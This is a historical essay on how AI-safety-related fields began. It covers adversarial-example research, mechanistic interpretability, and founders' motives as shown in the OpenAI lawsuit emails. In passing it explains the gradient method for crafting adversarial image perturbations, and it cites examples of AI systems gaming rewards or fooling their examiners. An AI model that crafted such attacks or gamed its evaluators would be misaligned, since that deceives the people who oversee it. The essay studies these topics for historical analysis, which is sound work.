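Goodfellow gave an unusually careful account at a security workshop in 2018. In the written version, *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018), he says that Biggio's work was published earlier in 2013 than Szegedy's, and that the two groups made their discoveries at roughly the same time. He adds that the first written record he has of Szegedy's work is a 2012 email from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Readers can tell that the first claim rests on publication dates, the second is his judgement, and the third depends on a document he has.

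In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) had traced related work back only as far as Szegedy's paper. By 2018 Goodfellow was crediting a rival group that his own paper had left out, which makes his admission more believable. But he was speaking to security researchers, many of whom probably knew Biggio's work, so leaving it out again would have been riskier. He also kept some distance from the older research by saying that protecting simpler models was very different from securing neural networks.

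The email would be a record from the time, but so far readers have only Goodfellow's description of it. If he published it with its mail-server headers, it would show that Bengio knew something of Szegedy's work in 2012, so Szegedy could hardly have taken the idea from a paper published in 2013. If the email described the altered pictures, it would also show that Szegedy already had his result, but if it mentioned just his tests of how networks respond to small changes, it would show only that he was working on the subject.

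The email could not show that Szegedy had the idea before Biggio, whose group may have its own drafts and emails from 2012. It also could not show whether Szegedy knew the research on spam, and it would explain why he did the work only if Bengio mentioned the reason.

Biggio and Roli's own history contains evidence, perhaps unintentionally, about who discovered the effect first. They recall getting their idea while reading a paper by Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov about a detector for malicious PDF files. The most aggressive attack Šrndić and Laskov could think of had succeeded with only 0.025 percent of the files, and they suspected the detector was safe because it was nonlinear. Biggio and Roli wondered what would happen if an attack were designed for nonlinear classifiers. The detector paper came out in 2013. If they first read it then, and if Bengio's email describes the finding, Szegedy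 discovered the effect first, although Biggio published first. But Šrndić and Laskov became coauthors of Biggio's paper, so the group may have seen a draft earlier, and a dated manuscript would be better evidence of the order than anyone's memory.

This history also differs slightly from the 2013 paper. In 2017 Biggio and Roli wrote that the answer, the gradient, had been "readily available". In 2013 their group had said that a technique by a researcher named Golland inspired the approach, but the later account doesn't mention Golland. As with Laue's crystals, the idea may have seemed more obvious once it was widely used.

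Goodfellow calls the discoveries concurrent and Biggio and Roli call them parallel, so the two sides agree on the most important point, even though each would gain by portraying the other as a follower. The two groups probably did reach the result independently. Such a coincidence isn't surprising, because promising problems attract rivals more often than average ones do.

### The reasons they gave at the time

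Dalvi and colleagues began with people who try to defeat automatic detection, such as spammers, fraudsters, computer intruders and terrorists. Soon afterwards, in *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek also named spam, intrusion and terrorism. They objected that earlier work unrealistically assumed that the attacker knows everything about the classifier. Biggio's group opened with spam, malware and network intrusion. All three groups wanted to protect systems from attackers who already existed.

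Szegedy et al.'s "Intriguing properties of neural networks" presents two surprising properties, and adversarial examples are the second. The first concerns whether individual units have a meaning of their own, which is a question about interpretability. The paper's introduction does not mention an attacker, and the practical benefit the paper suggests is that training on adversarial examples might make networks more accurate on ordinary data.

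Biggio and Roli, citing one of Goodfellow's talks, add that Szegedy's group had been trying to see what networks learn. The group looked for the smallest change that would make a network classify one object as another, and expected the object's shape or the background to change visibly. This fits the group's paper, half of which is about the meaning of units. But the claim that the group expected a visible change and didn't see one comes from a participant's talk several years later, and isn't in the paper's introduction.

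A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues wanted to explain why adversarial examples exist and to use them in training. Training a network on them reduced its error rate on ordinary handwritten digits from 0.94 to 0.84 percent. Their introduction mentions neither security nor the dangers of advanced AI.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016), a list of research problems, clearly expresses worry about AI accidents, including catastrophic ones. It describes a cleaning robot that earns rewards when the office looks clean. If a neural network judges the cleanliness, the robot might find an input that the network mistakes for a clean office. The robot would then have produced an adversarial example for itself. The paper suggests ten approaches to keep systems from cheating on their rewards, and one is to make them resistant to such inputs. It lists attacks by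 malicious outsiders separately, under "security", among related problems.

*Concrete Problems* is good evidence that some safety researchers found adversarial robustness useful by mid-2016, but not that they started the research, because the paper cites results that were already one and a half to two and a half years old. Adversarial examples also take up only a few sentences of this long paper.

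Introductions are limited evidence of motive, because authors write them to persuade reviewers, and Gilbert and Mulkay found that research papers leave out much of the personal side of the work. Someone in Szegedy's group may have worried about superintelligence in 2013 without saying so. Three of its members, Goodfellow, Ilya Sutskever and Wojciech Zaremba, were among the many people Amodei and colleagues thanked for comments or discussions in 2016. If any of them now recalled having this worry from the start, it would take a document from 2012 or 2013 to rule out the possibility that the worry began later and they misremembered when.

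The claim that the founders worked on adversarial robustness for safety is true of the security researchers if "safety" means protection from attackers. If it means preventing an AI catastrophe, the papers don't support the claim for either group of founders, though it is true of some people who took up the subject later.

### Why the number of papers rose

Goodfellow's explanation for the timing of the field's growth doesn't involve any founder's motive. He said in 2018 that adversarial examples had not interested most researchers while machine-learning models made mistakes all the time. In about 2013, models began to match people on several standard tests, and it was suddenly puzzling that a model that did so well could mistake a slightly altered picture for something else.

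If he is right, the number of papers should have stayed low until about 2013 and risen afterwards. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) counts the attack and defence papers that later survey articles cited. Both kinds were rare until about 2015. From about 2016, as the field grew, attack papers outnumbered defence papers, and the gap was widest in 2021. The count omits papers that no survey cited, including many recent ones that surveys haven't yet covered, but these omissions probably didn't create the rise around 2016.

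This fits poorly with a take-off in 2004 or 2007. Biggio and Roli subtitled their history "Ten Years After the Rise of Adversarial Machine Learning", but the rise they date to about 2007 consisted of workshops, a journal issue and a modest number of papers. Their dates are right for the origin of a small field.

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher known for his work on adversarial examples, kept a list of all papers on them. His reading list for newcomers (2018), last updated in November 2019, put the full list at more than 1,000 papers. The full list had 13,697 entries when it stopped updating in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, which announced a continuation. About nine-tenths of the papers therefore came after 2019, at an average of roughly 2,000 a year. The reasons adversarial examples were interesting in 2013 may have little to do with why thousands of people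 were writing about them ten years later.

Such a list can also make the field look younger than it is. In their 2018 survey, Serban and colleagues treat "adversarial classification", "evasion attack" and "adversarial examples" as equivalent terms. Szegedy's group introduced the last of these, so anyone who counts only papers that use it will conclude that the field began with that group.

The yearly counts are compatible with Goodfellow's explanation, but several other possible causes arrived at almost the same time:

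| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 2013 | Image classifiers match people on some tests |
| December 2013 | Szegedy and colleagues post their paper |
| December 2014 | Goodfellow and colleagues publish a fast way to make adversarial examples |
| 2015 | An open letter calls for research on robust and beneficial AI, and the Future of Life Institute runs a grant programme |
| June 2016 | Amodei and colleagues publish *Concrete Problems* |
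| About 2016 | Attack papers begin to outnumber defence papers |

Good performance alone can't have been enough to start a boom. Dalvi and colleagues wrote that simple spam filters were quite successful at first, until spammers learned to fool them. So in 2004, at least the people who ran a filter that normally worked already had reason to be interested in its mistakes, but no boom followed.

The fast method of December 2014 probably helped, because it made the research faster. A simple classifier multiplies each number in an image by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have an average size of *m*, and an attacker shifts each of *n* numbers by a tiny amount *ε* in whichever direction raises the total, the total rises by *ε* × *m* × *n*. With 150,000 numbers, an average weight of 0.01 and shifts of 0.007, it rises by 10.5, though the change in each pixel is invisible. Goodfellow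 and colleagues argued that deep networks behave enough like this for the same method to work. An attacker can find the directions by calculating the gradient once, instead of running the slow search that Szegedy's group had used.

Researchers also had a simple contest to work on, in which one side builds a classifier and the other tries to fool it by changing each picture by no more than a fixed amount. Goodfellow warned that this was a toy game and mostly irrelevant to practical security, but he thought it had attracted so much attention because it was simple and extremely hard for defenders to win. Many defences seemed to work until somebody broke them, so a single defence could lead to several papers.

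Safety arguments and safety money arrived in 2015 and 2016, just before or during the rise, so we can't rule them out as a cause from the dates alone. But there is little positive evidence that they caused it. The grant acknowledged in *Concrete Problems* went to Paul Christiano, who was working on a different subject. In their 2020 survey of the literature on image recognition, Serban and colleagues found two main reasons for studying adversarial examples: attackers might exploit them, and they reveal a weakness that could keep companies from using the technology. Fear of an AI catastrophe was not among them. The survey credited Szegedy's surprising result with setting off the wave of papers on deep networks.

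The claim that worry about AI catastrophe made adversarial robustness grow is therefore unsupported, though it may be true of a small part of the field. Goodfellow's explanation is better, but it is incomplete without the spread of deep learning and a method that needed little compute. Someone could test the safety claim by drawing a random sample of papers from each year between 2014 and 2020 and recording which ones acknowledge a safety funder or mention long-term risks. If safety concerns drove the growth, the share of such papers should be large around 2016, before the subject became fashionable for other reasons.

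### Whether the field needed its founders

Adversarial robustness passes the different-motive test more clearly than RLHF does. Two groups found much the same weakness at about the same time, but one was trying to stop criminals and the other was trying to understand neural networks. Both papers would very probably have appeared without any concern about AI catastrophe, so the claim that this work depended on that concern fails.

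Biggio's group wasn't necessary for the take-off either. If the 2012 email is what Goodfellow says it is, Szegedy's work was under way before Biggio's paper came out. The deep-learning researchers who followed Szegedy mostly ignored the older literature, and Biggio and Roli complain that these researchers later rediscovered several of its methods, such as practising an attack on a copy of the target. This supports Biggio and Roli's claim to priority but weakens any claim that they caused the growth, since researchers who had to rediscover the methods didn't learn them from the inventors.

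Szegedy's group has the strongest claim that the field would have taken off later without its work, because its result was the one that caught people's attention. Even so, the delay would probably have been short. Biggio's attack already worked on small neural networks, and anyone training a deep network was already calculating gradients. Someone only had to apply them to the image instead of the network's weights. A delay of one to three years seems more likely than ten, but this is a guess, and spam researchers had published related results for nine years before most neural network researchers noticed.

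## Interpretability: two communities with two histories

Interpretability has two founding stories because two communities studied the insides of language models for years without reading much of each other's work. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) told both stories in *Mechanistic?* and found four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability". In the strict sense, it is research that finds what inside a network causes its behavior, and in a looser sense, any research that looks inside one. People also use the term for all interpretability research, or for whatever a particular community produces, so a paper can count as mechanistic because of who wrote it.

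### The language researchers

Around 2016, language researchers began publishing close analyses of what neural networks had learned about grammar. One of their methods, probing, is still common. A researcher feeds sentences to a network, records the numbers that one layer produces for each word, and trains a small separate program to predict from those numbers whether the word is, for example, a noun. If the program predicts well, the layer contains that information, though the network may not use it. Other researchers looked for single units that responded to sentiment or syntax, and often altered those units to see whether the network's behaviour changed.

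In 2018 these researchers held the first BlackboxNLP workshop. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, it immediately became one of the most popular workshops at any conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main society for research on language and computers. In 2020 the ACL gave the subject its own track at its main conference.

Most people in machine learning paid more attention to computer vision than to natural language processing. Saphra examined the papers at a large machine-learning conference in 2020 and found that over three times as many cited the leading computer-vision conference as cited any ACL conference, where language-processing research is published. In vision, interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to a network's decision.

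### The newcomers

Chris Olah's group at OpenAI also worked on vision, but it wanted to explain how a network's units work together. It looked for circuits, small sets of connected units that do one job, such as building a detector for curves out of detectors for lines. Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" for this research, and the group first used the term publicly in a series of articles that began in March 2020. Some of the group moved to Anthropic, where they switched to language models in 2021, about five years after the language researchers started.

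A community grew up around this work. Many of its members came from outside language research, and some from outside machine learning. They had often joined because of arguments that language models might threaten humanity's existence and that understanding the models would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs, forums and chat servers, and some argued against publishing at all because it might speed up AI. Many language researchers didn't know the community existed. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that the newcomers may have mistaken the language researchers' silence for lack of interest.

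When the newcomers began submitting papers to conferences, language researchers complained on social media. One wrote that it was again the time of year "when we reinvent probing". Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one paper had not engaged with about five years of work on its subject.

Saphra and Wiegreffe did not survey the newcomers about their reasons. They also assigned papers to the newer community if the lead authors had entered the field through it or through research on AI alignment, so the link between that community and worry about AI partly follows from how they defined the community. But *Transparency and AGI safety*, an essay written while the circuits team was still at OpenAI, supports their account. It discusses why people concerned with humanity's long-term future should care about seeing inside networks, and recommends the team's work to them.

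### How a reading list becomes a founding story

The older history could drop out of sight without anyone lying. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often start their reading on language models with papers from 2021 or 2022. Suppose a student in 2023 works through a guide whose oldest paper is Anthropic's from 2021, which the later papers cite. She concludes that the research began there and writes an introduction for newcomers that starts in the same place. Every sentence in the guide and her introduction may be true, but their readers wrongly conclude that nothing came before.

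*A Technical Primer on Mechanistic Interpretability*, a guide on LessWrong, begins its account of the field with the 2020 essay by Olah's group. That is a sensible place to start when teaching people about circuits, and it misleads only those who read it as history.

Researchers' citing habits have the same effect. *From Insights to Actions* (2024) mentions an earlier finding that most of the papers researchers cite are no more than five years old. If so, a 2019 paper would draw mainly on work from 2014 onwards, including the first studies of grammar in neural networks, while a 2026 paper would draw mainly on work from 2021 onwards, when the newcomers arrived. Reviews can also leave out early work deliberately. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) covers research from 2018 onwards, emphasises the last two years, and includes older work only if it is relevant to the foundations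 or to recent methods.

Researchers also credit methods to later papers instead of earlier ones. In activation patching, a researcher runs a network on a normal input and a corrupted one, then repeats the corrupted run with one component's activity copied from the normal run. If this restores the right answer, that component matters. Neel Nanda, whose guides have introduced many people to the field, credited the technique to a 2022 paper, but Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that two other teams had already applied it to language models in 2020.

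### What the older community concedes

Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the older community and presented their paper at that community's workshop, BlackboxNLP. Much of the paper documents how newcomers rediscovered what language researchers already knew. Yet they conclude that the newer community is responsible for the field's "newfound popularity". This looks like a statement against interest, since they could easily have left it out and some of their audience won't have liked it.

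They gave the newcomers credit for attracting attention but kept the credit for ideas, which scientists value more, so they conceded less than it seems. They were also arguing that the two communities should work together, and a compliment helps with that. The compliment is slightly barbed, too: they explain the appeal of the word "mechanistic" by saying that students need advisors, funders need people to fund, and "there is free pizza".

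So they probably meant what they said, and university researchers are well placed to notice what attracts students. Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, independently remarked that incoming doctoral students were most excited about mechanistic interpretability. But neither remark shows how much of the growth the newcomers caused, or whether these students worried about AI or just wanted to work on something fashionable. The popularity was also not entirely new. Belinkov wrote in 2023 that BlackboxNLP had been the largest workshop in language research for several years.

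### Olah's explanation of the term

In 2024 Olah explained on social media why he had introduced the term. Many of his colleagues at Google Brain, where he worked before OpenAI, deeply distrusted saliency maps. Shortly before he left, a senior colleague told him on a walk that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted a name that would make such people realise his work was different and look again.

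There is no known record of the walk, but the rest of Olah's account fits the documents. Other researchers had been publishing criticism of saliency maps since 2016. *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Olah and others, still presented attribution, the family of methods that includes saliency maps, as one of the field's two main lines of research. In *Zoom In* (March 2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues contrasted their approach with most interpretability work, which they said looked for simple explanations of a whole network. Olah therefore seems to have distanced himself from other methods between 2017 and 2020, and he remembers doing so around 2018.

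He says he chose the name to win over sceptical colleagues. He doesn't mention safety, although he now works for a company that says it took up the subject for safety reasons. That omission makes his account more credible, because he would have had good reason to mention safety if he had wanted a neater story.

### Olah's reasons for the work

Olah was trying to understand neural networks before he is known to have connected this work with AI safety. In his 2015 blog post *Visualizing Representations*, based mostly on his work as an intern at Google, he said his real goal was to understand what goes on inside the networks. He wanted to open the "black box" and turn machine learning into a tool that "extends the human mind". The post does not mention AI safety.

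Olah was publicly concerned about safety by June 2016, when he announced *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper he had co-written, in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016). He summarised the paper's five research problems, none of which was understanding the inside of a network.

The two interests appear together in March 2018. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018), a post on Google's research blog, still described how neural networks do what they do as one of the most exciting questions in deep learning. The longer article it announced also suggested that people could use interpretability to give a model feedback on its reasoning as well as its answers. Olah and his coauthors warned that a model trained this way might learn to fool its examiners.

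The clearest record is *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), a forum post that the safety researcher Evan Hubinger wrote after long discussions with Olah. It lists four ways Olah thought interpretability could help, in order of importance: checking a model for problems before release, designing models deliberately instead of by trial and error, giving feedback on a model's reasoning, and learning from what a model knows without letting it act. Olah's team was already practising the first with a game in which one researcher secretly altered a network and another had to find the change by looking inside it.

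Olah replied that this was a pretty accurate description of his "present views", but did not say that he had held them in 2015. He also asked readers to credit the ideas to a circle of researchers around *Distill*, an online journal he had founded, and said that not all of them would agree with his views on safety. So an account of his motives doesn't describe those of all the founders.

This evidence suggests that he was motivated first by curiosity, and that safety became a reason between 2016 and 2018. An email from 2014 could still show that he had thought of both from the beginning, but his memory alone is not enough to establish that.

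*Zoom In* shows how one paper could appeal to people with different motives. It begins with microscopes and the discovery of cells, and suggests a new science might be starting in the same way. Yet Hubinger recommended it to readers of a safety forum on the day it came out.

### Other reasons why the field grew

The spread of Transformer networks probably enlarged the field but cannot have started it, because the first language papers studied older networks. The Transformer was introduced in 2017 and soon dominated tests of language ability, and many people wanted to know how it worked. Wiegreffe (2024), in slides for a talk on the paper, places the first rise of interpretability across deep learning between 2015 and 2017.

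Governments also asked for explanations. The US defence agency DARPA started its Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme in 2017. The European Union's data-protection law, which took effect in May 2018, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of some automated decisions. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) searched the Web of Science, a database of academic papers, for the phrase "explainable artificial intelligence" and found two papers from 2017, 22 from 2018 and rapid growth after that.

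These dates fit, but they would also fit if the spread of deep learning had caused the increase. And since DARPA's programme had the same name as the search phrase, some researchers may only have renamed what they were doing. Whatever its cause, this growth had little to do with the newcomers, as the later counts by Kowalska and Kwaśnicka show:

| Year | Papers on "explainable artificial intelligence" | Papers on "mechanistic interpretability" |
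|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 934 | 3 |
| 2023 | 1,274 | 9 |
| 2024 | 1,963 | 23 |

Papers on mechanistic interpretability increased almost eightfold in two years, while those on explainable AI only doubled. But in 2024 there were about 85 papers on explainable AI for each one on mechanistic interpretability. The real gap was smaller, because the database leaves out blogs and forums, and many papers on mechanistic interpretability don't use the phrase. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) searched for interpretability papers on language models alone and found 14,676 candidates before screening.

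DARPA and European law are therefore more plausible causes of explainable AI than of the newer community, which formed several years later and mostly outside universities. Saphra and Wiegreffe's history doesn't connect the newer community to either.

Money from people worried about AI better explains that community's growth. MATS, a training programme, has brought in researchers from outside machine learning since 2021. By November of that year, people were discussing online a call for interpretability proposals from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money, have given millions for mechanistic interpretability. They point to three funders but give no breakdown. Even $2 million would pay 40 people $50,000 each for a year, which is a lot of people in a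 field this small.

AI companies also hired researchers. When Olah joined Anthropic, 80,000 Hours described the company as a new "$100 million research company", but that figure covers all its work, not just interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that industry's resources and research have significantly advanced the field and that company teams strongly influence it. It also warns that companies can misuse the results. In 2023, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued against regulation by falsely claiming that recent advances had solved the black-box problem.

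The grants, the training programme and Anthropic's move into language models all date from around 2021, the year after OpenAI released GPT-3, so comparing dates can't separate their effects. Some of these factors are also compatible with the safety explanation. If a donor who fears catastrophe pays the salary of a student who is only interested in the puzzles, the donor's worry has helped the field grow even though the student doesn't share it.

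More recently, language models may have become the main cause of the field's growth. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability at three conferences or journals in 2025, 3.7 times as many as the previous year. It attributes the demand for this work to the use of large models in areas such as medicine and law. That is plausible, but the count doesn't test it. Part of the increase may come from language researchers who have started to call their work mechanistic.

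### How later surveys tell the story

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka repeated the story of the two communities in November 2025, about a year after Saphra and Wiegreffe told it, with two changes. They wrote that the language community arose because of advanced Transformer models, when the newcomers were already at work. Saphra and Wiegreffe had dated the language community's first papers to 2016, before the Transformer existed. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also cited Saphra and Wiegreffe for the claim that both communities shared the goal of AI safety. Saphra and Wiegreffe had written that social responsibility, curiosity and the wish to improve their tools motivated both communities, and that many of the newcomers were also concerned about catastrophe.

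A reader who saw only the 2025 survey would think that concern about AI safety had motivated everyone in the field. The mistake looks innocent, and Kowalska and Kwaśnicka had no obvious interest in making it. But another survey could now cite them, and the claim would seem to have two sources. Their paper counts are new evidence about the field's growth, but their history adds no evidence because it comes from Saphra and Wiegreffe. *What Is Mechanistic Interpretability*, a newsletter article, takes its history from the same source but says so, so readers can see that it adds no evidence.

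*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts the history much earlier. It mentions research from 1986 on how networks spread a concept over many units, and a 1991 study that followed a network's internal state as it read a sentence word by word. It says that work on probing flourished between 2016 and 2019. It gives both safety and scientific curiosity as reasons to study the subject, and says that separate communities later came together under the label "mechanistic interpretability".

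This survey adds evidence about which work came first, because anyone can look up the dates of the old papers. But it is not an independent check on the story of the two communities. Saphra co-wrote it, and Saphra and Wiegreffe had thanked two of the other co-authors, Fazl Barez and Yanai Elazar, for discussing the 2024 paper with them.

A long history can mislead as much as a short one. The 1986 and 1991 studies did not found a field of interpretability, and Barez and colleagues count them as part of its history only "from today's perspective". Barez and colleagues also include Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons*, and write that its results contributed to the temporary decline of neural networks. That claim is a mild form of the official history that Olazaran disputed thirty years earlier.

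### Judging the four claims

Amodei's claim about motive is well supported for Anthropic. Olah had explained how interpretability could make AI safer more than a year before the company existed, and his team had begun to test one of the ideas. The claim is weaker for Olah's first work on interpretability, and no evidence supports it for the language researchers.

The priority claim depends on what Amodei meant by "the field" when he called Olah its co-founder. Olah coined the term and helped to found the community that uses it. But he was not the first to study the inside of a neural network, and he never said he was. In 2015 he pointed to similar work by Andrej Karpathy and wrote that his own contribution was not the basic idea but "taking it really seriously". *Zoom In* also says that two of its three main claims had appeared before in some form. Amodei is more careful in his essay than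 he was on the podcast. He calls Olah one of the first to attempt a truly systematic programme, and admits that the places where he himself worked colour his view.

The growth claim is partly true. Google had published interpretability research by 2018 and OpenAI had a team for it in 2019, both with Olah's involvement, which contradicts Amodei's statement that other companies began this work after Anthropic did. Anthropic may still have led Google and OpenAI to do more. In 2023 it published promising results with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many simpler features. Saphra and Wiegreffe list eleven follow-up papers from 2024, one by Anthropic and others by researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Worry about AI catastrophe was also probably the main reason the newer community grew in its first few years. By 2024 Nanda was pleased that people outside effective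 altruism had begun to use the term "mechanistic interpretability", which suggests that until then most people who used it were in the movement. But worry about catastrophe can't explain why language researchers filled their workshops before 2020.

Researchers would certainly have studied the inside of language models even if nobody had worried about catastrophe, because by 2020 they were already using probing, activation patching and studies of single units. But they might not have found everything the safety researchers did. Earlier studies had described single attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that determine which earlier words the model draws on. Anthropic's researchers showed how pairs of heads work together to continue a repeated pattern, such as predicting B after "ABABA". In vision, Saphra and Wiegreffe think the circuits approach was new. Without the safety researchers,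 the field would probably be smaller and more focused on linguistics, and would have reached circuits later.

Some people who worry about AI catastrophe doubt that mechanistic interpretability will help, and Saphra and Wiegreffe think that this community might one day turn away from the field and withdraw some of its funding. That would provide a better test, because if research on circuits continued at the same pace, it would no longer depend on the worry that helped it grow.

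## What corroboration each kind of claim needs

Anyone checking a founder's account of a field needs different records for each claim in it. Olah's 2015 blog post is good evidence of why he studied neural networks, but not of why students joined the field five years later. Yearly counts of papers show when a field grew but not why its founder began.

| Claim | Records that can support it | Records that settle little |
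|---|---|---|
| Motive: "we did it for safety" | Private notes and letters from before the work succeeded, and choices that cost the founder something | Later interviews, company announcements |
| Priority: "we were first" | Dated drafts, code or data, preferably in somebody else's keeping | The date a paper appeared online |
| Growth: "the field followed us" | Yearly counts of papers and people, with the reasons newcomers gave when they joined | The founder's own correspondence with admirers |
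| Counterfactual: "without us it would have come later" | The progress of independent teams, and places where the supposed cause was absent | The founder's memory of how few people cared |

Evidence for a motive claim is more reliable if it predates the field's success, because success changes both what people remember and what they gain by claiming a particular motive. A draft can support a priority claim, but people can alter the dates of files on their own computers, so a copy in a colleague's inbox or a journal's records is better evidence.

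Yearly counts can refute a growth claim if the rise began before anyone had heard of the founder, but they can't prove one, because several possible causes often arrive together, as they did with adversarial examples around 2015. A historian also has to find out why newcomers joined. Newcomers misremember too, so their application essays and first emails to a supervisor are better evidence than their recollections ten years later.

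To test a counterfactual claim, a historian can look for laboratories that had the same computers and data but no contact with the founder or anyone who shared her worry. If they took up the subject at about the same time, the worry wasn't necessary for the field to take off. Such laboratories are hard to find in AI, where researchers post their papers online and often change employers.

### Motives in the OpenAI emails

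AI companies seldom let historians read their founders' emails, but a lawsuit made many of OpenAI's public. Elon Musk had co-founded OpenAI and given it $38 million. In February 2024 he sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, alleging that they "stole a charity" by adding a for-profit arm. The evidence included hundreds of pages of private emails, texts and meeting notes, as well as Brockman's diaries (Gold and Delouya, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*, 2026). In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late. It did not rule on the merits (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026), so the verdict doesn't establish what the founders intended.

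Musk has since told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, a founder of Google, had not taken AI safety seriously enough. *OpenAI email archives*, a compilation on LessWrong, lets readers compare this account with what the founders wrote at the time.

On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he proposed that safety should be "a first-class requirement". In November he planned a rule requiring board approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity. The founders announced OpenAI in December. Safety, in the sense of preventing catastrophe, was therefore among their stated reasons at least six months before they had an organization to defend.

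Rivalry with Google was also one of Musk's reasons. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury that Musk had really cared about winning the AI race with Google (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In February 2016, Musk wrote that Google's laboratory DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news". He could have written that because he hated losing or because he feared that a single company would control a dangerous technology. The emails show that both reasons were present, but not whether either would have been enough alone.

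Altman's early emails were private, but he was writing to a possible donor who feared AI, so he had a reason to stress safety. In June 2015 he also suggested holding back a letter on regulation until the laboratory was under way, then publishing it with a message beginning "now that we are doing this, I've been thinking a lot". Anyone who relied on that message would date his thinking too late.

Choices that cost people money are harder to fake, but they show that a motive was strong without identifying it. OpenAI first offered each founding researcher a salary of $175,000, plus a bonus or shares. Brockman noted in February 2016 that one of them had received a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's laboratory. Something other than salary must have attracted that researcher. It may have been OpenAI's mission, the colleagues, the freedom to publish or the chance that a new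 laboratory would become important.

The most revealing email came from Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research chief, on 20 September 2017, while the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and to prevent a dictatorship by whoever controlled the most powerful AI. They also admitted that they had let "the idea of financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their decisions. This was a statement against interest, made at the time to the people whose trust they most needed, and a founder telling the story years later could easily leave it out.

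In the same email, they told Altman that his reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed, and asked whether building advanced AI was truly his main motivation. If they couldn't tell after almost two years of working with him, a colleague's later testimony about someone else's motives should not count for much either.

### How documents mislead

Brockman and Sutskever also wrote, "We did not speak our full truth during the negotiation." A historian with only their earlier messages would have had genuine, correctly dated documents that left out their worries.

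Documents for the public have even more obvious purposes. In November 2015, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI's announcement should above all appeal to the researchers it wanted to hire. Musk suggested one version for the general public, so that people would root for the new laboratory, and a more detailed one for recruits. In December he wrote, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent." The announcement may still have been sincere, but its writers chose which reasons to include with its readers in mind.

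They did the same when explaining why they shared their research. In January 2016, Sutskever wrote to his co-founders that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and that it would be fine to stop later. Musk replied, "Yup." In March, Brockman drafted answers for a fact-checker at *Wired* magazine. He described the same policy, including the possibility of becoming less open if a technology was dangerous, but the only reason he gave was to do what would most benefit the world.

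Researchers also tailor the reasons in their grant proposals to the funder. Suppose an engineer seeks money for the same research from a road-safety charity and a camera company, and writes about crashes to the charity and sharper pictures to the company. Both proposals are honest, but either one alone would give a misleading idea of her motive. A historian who finds both should give less weight to reasons that appear in only one, and more weight to a reason the engineer gave to a funder who didn't care about it.

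People who report to a funder also tend to sound confident. OpenAI (2024) published a July 2017 update in which Sutskever promised Musk to "completely solve the problem of adversarial examples by the end of August". Researchers were still publishing thousands of papers on them in 2025. The update is therefore poor evidence of how close anyone was to a solution, though it is excellent evidence that OpenAI was working on the problem that summer. Sutskever also gave no reason for the work, which he listed alongside a robot hand and a program that played a video game. A founder's reason for starting a safety-minded company isn't necessarily the reason for every project there.

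Written records can also omit important things. In December 2018, Altman told Musk that he was happy to discuss fundraising and computer hardware but would "prefer not to put either of those in email". An archive of OpenAI's emails will therefore understate how important money was. Lawyers also selected these documents for a dispute about OpenAI's nonprofit status, so they contain little about why anyone chose a particular line of research.

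Both sides then made their own selections. In a court filing, Musk's lawyers wrote that he had insisted OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints the notes of the call, in which Musk asks how to move from a nonprofit to something "essentially philanthropic" that would also be a kind of for-profit company. The quoted words were accurate, but without the rest of the sentence they support almost the opposite conclusion.

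OpenAI had its own reasons for choosing what to print. Its post omits a line that Brockman wrote in September 2017, according to Fortune (2026): "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The judge quoted from his notes when she sent the case to trial. The post does include Brockman's statement that Musk could correctly say they had not been honest with him, which helps Musk's side. It also includes Sutskever's suggestion, on the same call, that the mission was to "minimize ex risk" (the risk of human extinction).

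A diary has no intended reader, which removes one reason to pretend. But people use diaries to try out thoughts they later reject. On one day in November 2017, Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever truly wanted a for-profit company, that they wanted Musk out, and that taking the nonprofit from him would be morally bankrupt. These lines show that Brockman had each thought, but a historian has to look at what he did next to find out which ones he acted on.

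Copying can change even the wording of a source. A reader of *OpenAI email archives* noticed that one sentence in the September 2017 email differs between the court's version and the one on OpenAI's website. The compiler had used AI to transcribe the emails and, after checking them all, found that it had corrected a typo and left out an email. These mistakes were harmless, but a historian whose argument depends on a single word should check the original.

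### How to interview a founder

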